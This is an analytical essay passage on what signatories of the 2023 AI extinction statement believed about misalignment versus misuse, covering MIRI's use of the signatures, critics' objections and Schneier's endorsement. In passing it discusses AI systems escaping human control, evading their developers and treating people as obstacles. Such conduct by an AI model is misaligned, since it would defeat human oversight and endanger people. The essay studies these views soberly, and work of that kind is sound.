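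Even a signatory who agrees with MIRI about the cause may disagree about the odds. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively soon. MIRI also quotes Hinton, who once suggested 10% over the next twenty years and another time said more than 50%.

Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, use the signatures in much the same way to promote their book. According to the jacket text of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), "hundreds of AI luminaries" signed a 2023 letter warning that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. The text then presents the two writers as signatories whose research shows that sufficiently smart AI systems will develop goals that conflict with ours. Each statement about the letter is roughly true, but together they lend the luminaries' authority to a thesis most of them had not endorsed.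 The book's online companion, *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?*, likewise describes AI systems that behave in ways nobody wanted, then immediately cites the "top scientists" who signed.

The organisers were not consistent about which risks the statement covered. The Center for AI Safety's press release referred to extinction from "advanced, future AI systems", where the statement the signatories had agreed to said only "AI". But according to Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote to CBS MoneyWatch at the time about "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. So Hendrycks, who ran the campaign, did not think the statement was only about misalignment.

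### What the sixteen support

Twelve of the sixteen signatories could be classified. All twelve think AI could cause a catastrophe, including Schneier, who rejects the extinction risk but worries about catastrophic risk from AI and robots. All but Schneier and Esvelt treat misalignment or loss of control as a serious danger, and five of those ten rank it first.

| Claim | Support among the twelve | Lowest share of the sixteen | Highest share of the sixteen |
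|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Misalignment is one serious way | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Misalignment is the main way | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

Counting the four open names (Hellman, Rees, Norvig and Aaronson) against a claim gives its lowest share, and counting them in favour gives its highest. The 75% for catastrophe is almost certainly too low, since all four signed a sentence about extinction. If the claim is narrowed to say that AI could cause extinction, Schneier no longer counts in favour, which leaves 11 of the twelve, and between 69% and 94% of the sixteen.

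A stricter reader might move six of the signatories towards misuse, but the number who support misalignment as one serious danger would also stay at ten. Each of the six has named misalignment or loss of control as a danger, or signed a text that does.

The share of the sixteen signatories who see misalignment as the main danger is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 13% to 75%, depending on how the close calls and the four unresolved names are classified.

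Aaronson's record contains slightly more than the table suggests. He endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the publisher's page quotes him as saying that readers will probably finish it convinced that governments need "a more cautious approach to AI". He also wants people to "debate its ideas", which doesn't mean he accepts them. His endorsement suggests that he takes misalignment seriously, and counting him that way would raise the lowest share for that claim from 63% to 69%. Whether he fears misalignment more than misuse remains open.

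Advocates can therefore cite this group as evidence that leading scientists consider misalignment a serious danger, but most of its members have not said that it is the main danger. Both figures may be too high for the full list, because the sixteen all talk about AI in public.

### Did most signatories think runaway AI was far off?

On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that it focused on the wrong danger. They wrote that "risks from AI" was ambiguous but implied "an autonomous rogue agent", and asked why the signatories had left out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. Lazar is a philosopher, Narayanan studies the effects of AI on society, and Howard is a founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning.

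The three also claimed that most signatories think "runaway AI is a way off yet" and that getting there will take a scientific advance nobody can foresee. If so, citing the signatures as a warning about imminent loss of control exaggerates what most signatories believe.

Lazar and colleagues gave no direct evidence for this claim. They quoted no signatory and cited no survey, and they published within hours of the launch, so they can hardly have asked many people. They did present the claim as an opinion, introducing it with "We think".

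The closest thing to evidence in the essay is an argument from behaviour about whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems, or the next ones, might kill everyone. The essay argues that company heads who believed this should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Researchers who believed it should stop trying to make current systems safe and call for their elimination. The signatories were mostly doing neither, so presumably they did not believe it.

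The company heads' decision to keep building AI is weak evidence that they weren't worried. Someone who expects rivals to carry on regardless may keep building even if frightened, and Amodei gave the Senate a similar reason for his own company's work. Behavior is better evidence of what academics believed, because they had less to lose. But Bengio and Russell had signed the March letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems, which is roughly what Lazar and colleagues thought a worried researcher would do.

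Signatories' statements that summer give the claim mixed support. Russell thought several breakthroughs were still missing, and Schneier quoted the passage on his blog and agreed with it. But Bengio told senators that loss of control might be only a few years away. Lazar and colleagues may have been right about most of the signatories, but nobody has shown that they were.

Even if the signatories expected misalignment to be decades away, they could still fear it. Many scientists who worried about climate change in the 1980s did not expect the worst of it in their own lifetimes. The essay describes the signatories as possibly "confident that it will someday occur", and a scientist who is confident that AI will one day run out of control has good reason to worry about misalignment, whenever she expects it to happen.

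Lazar and colleagues mainly wanted to show that other risks were more urgent, so how far off a risk is matters a great deal to their argument. They thought a global priority had to be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that in 2023 the world was still in a pandemic and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Someone could consistently accept all of this and still think that misaligned AI is the worst danger in the long run.

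#### The "rogue human"

Their argument about misuse is stronger. They wrote that whatever harm we fear from a rogue AI will be "far more likely at a much earlier stage" from a "rogue human" with AI's assistance. They did not explain why, but a person can provide whatever the system lacks, such as a motive, a bank account or a pair of hands in a laboratory. A system acting alone has to manage every step without its developers noticing, so it has to be more capable.

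Most of the sixteen who have said anything about timing agree. The espionage campaign that used Claude also came before the Hugging Face break-in, but only by ten months, and neither attack was close to a catastrophe.

The argument is weaker for extinction. A terrorist who wants to kill thousands of people usually also wants his own side to survive, so he has no reason to wipe out humanity. Hinton worries that an AI system might treat all people as obstacles. Misalignment can therefore be the more likely cause of extinction even if misuse is the more likely cause of most other disasters.

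Lazar and colleagues were also suspicious of the company heads on the list. They feared that rules against future rogue systems would strengthen the same firms that were asking for them. That is a fair reason to discount what Altman or Hassabis says about regulation, but a much weaker reason to discount the views of a retired professor such as Barto.

### What does a signature add?

A scientist who ranks misuse first may still worry about misalignment. Esvelt, the only misuse-first signatory among the sixteen, seemed to share Max Tegmark's worry about superintelligence. A statement can also let scientists endorse both worries without choosing between them. In September 2024, three Turing Award winners and a dozen other scientists signed a letter warning that "loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems" could be catastrophic for all of humanity, as Fortune (2024) reported.

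Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the most famous signatories, have all argued at length that people could lose control of AI, so advocates don't need to infer their views from the May 2023 sentence. ControlAI quotes Russell as saying that moving towards superintelligence "without any concrete plan to control it is completely unacceptable", and quoting him this way doesn't overstate his position. Writers risk overstating agreement when they attribute these three signatories' views to the hundreds of people whose names appear below theirs.

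The word "extinction" is some evidence of what those other people feared. Killing everyone with a virus or a cyberattack is hard, so a scientist who mainly fears attackers has less reason to choose that word over "catastrophe". The circumstances of the statement also suggest a fear of misalignment. In an Associated Press report on the launch, O'Brien quoted David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who said that colleagues hesitated to speak out because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". Krueger was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" himself, but he thought the most controversial risk had historically been extinction caused by AI systems that get out of control.

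Scientists could already warn about bioweapons without embarrassment. So if the Center for AI Safety wanted to help people voice a fear they found awkward to admit, it probably meant the fear of AI escaping human control, and some signatories will have understood that.

A signature is evidence that someone feared misalignment most only to the extent that people with that fear were more willing to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the scientists who saw the statement feared misalignment most and half feared misuse most. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second signed, two-thirds of the signatures would come from people who feared misalignment most. If both groups signed at the same rate, a signature would be no evidence of which danger the signer feared most. Nobody has measured these rates. Schneier signed without paying attention to the word "extinction", which suggests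 that the difference between them is smaller than it might be.

An advocate who wants signatures that are clearly about control can cite the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence instead. But The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports that royals and television personalities signed it too, so the list as a whole is weaker evidence of scientific opinion.

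### Did Schneier change his mind?

Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, but two years later he endorsed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some readers took this to mean he had changed his mind. Others, who knew his blog, were surprised and pointed to his earlier scepticism.

In a two-sentence endorsement on the publisher's page, Schneier calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". He adds that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments" and work to make AI more beneficial than harmful. The same wording appears in *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fuller collection on the book's website.

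He doesn't say whether he is a sceptic or a believer. He had already called AI a risk "worth taking seriously" in 2023, so "very real risks" isn't a new view for him. A convert probably wouldn't have written the second sentence, and would be more likely to tell sceptics that they were wrong.

On the front page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares printed only the first sentence of Schneier's comment. Visitors see him praise a book on "very real risks" under that title, but they don't see his mention of sceptics. The same page carries the jacket text about the hundreds of luminaries who warned of extinction in 2023. Schneier was one of them, but he had publicly disowned the part about extinction. The site's main endorsements page shortens his comment in the same way, though Yudkowsky and Soares also cut several other people's comments there.

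Shortening a blurb is normal in publishing, and here it did not always favour the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to human extinction, but conceded that this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". The publisher's page includes his scepticism and omits the concession, which would have helped the book's case.

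A MIRI staff member read more into the comments in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, posted before the book came out. The writer had believed that far more people privately found the extinction threat credible than would say so publicly, but now suspected that this was less true. Schneier's endorsement was among the first the post cited as evidence.

Not all the comments support that reading. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama White House on nuclear security, wrote that the book makes "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity, so he clearly accepted at least much of the thesis. Shanahan did not accept it, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, told readers they didn't have to agree with the book's predictions to find it worthwhile. Schneier's comment is closer to hers than to Wolfsthal's.

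Endorsements are also a poor sample of opinion, because the people promoting a book choose whom to ask and what to print. Some of the selection probably worked against the book, since the MIRI post reports that many American officials declined to comment publicly, often after praising the manuscript in private. We can't tell from the printed comments how many readers were convinced.

Schneier therefore stays in the "neither" category. He endorsed the book as something worth reading and arguing about, which shows more interest in the case for extinction risk than he showed in 2023. If he said in his own words that misaligned AI was a serious danger, eleven of the twelve would support that claim, up from ten.

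### Dismissing the whole list

Critics who treat Schneier's post as proof that the signatures mean nothing understate the agreement. Roose counted more than 350 signatories at the launch, so one public retraction is less than 0.3% of the list. Private doubts must be more common than that, since few people write a blog post to explain a signature they regret. But even among the sixteen, whose records are unusually full, Schneier is the only one known to have backed away from the word "extinction".

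The survey of pause-letter signatories is no better a reason to dismiss the May statement's signatures, because it covered 37 people who answered questions about a different text. It shows that people sign such letters for many reasons, but it can't show that the May signatories didn't mean what they signed.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to readers a week after the launch, he said that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He also relayed Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning's point that AI has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and do not share the fear. Manning may be right, though Ng mentioned no survey to support him. A quiet majority outside the list would be a good reason not to describe extinction worries as the consensus of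 AI researchers, but it would not be evidence about what the signatories believe.

Ng wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio, felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and planned to ask people who might explain the danger to him. He treated the signatures as a reason to look into the arguments, not as settling the question.

The record also doesn't support the claim that the signatories mostly fear misuse. Even if every close call and every unresolved name were counted as misuse-first, the total would be only eight of the sixteen.
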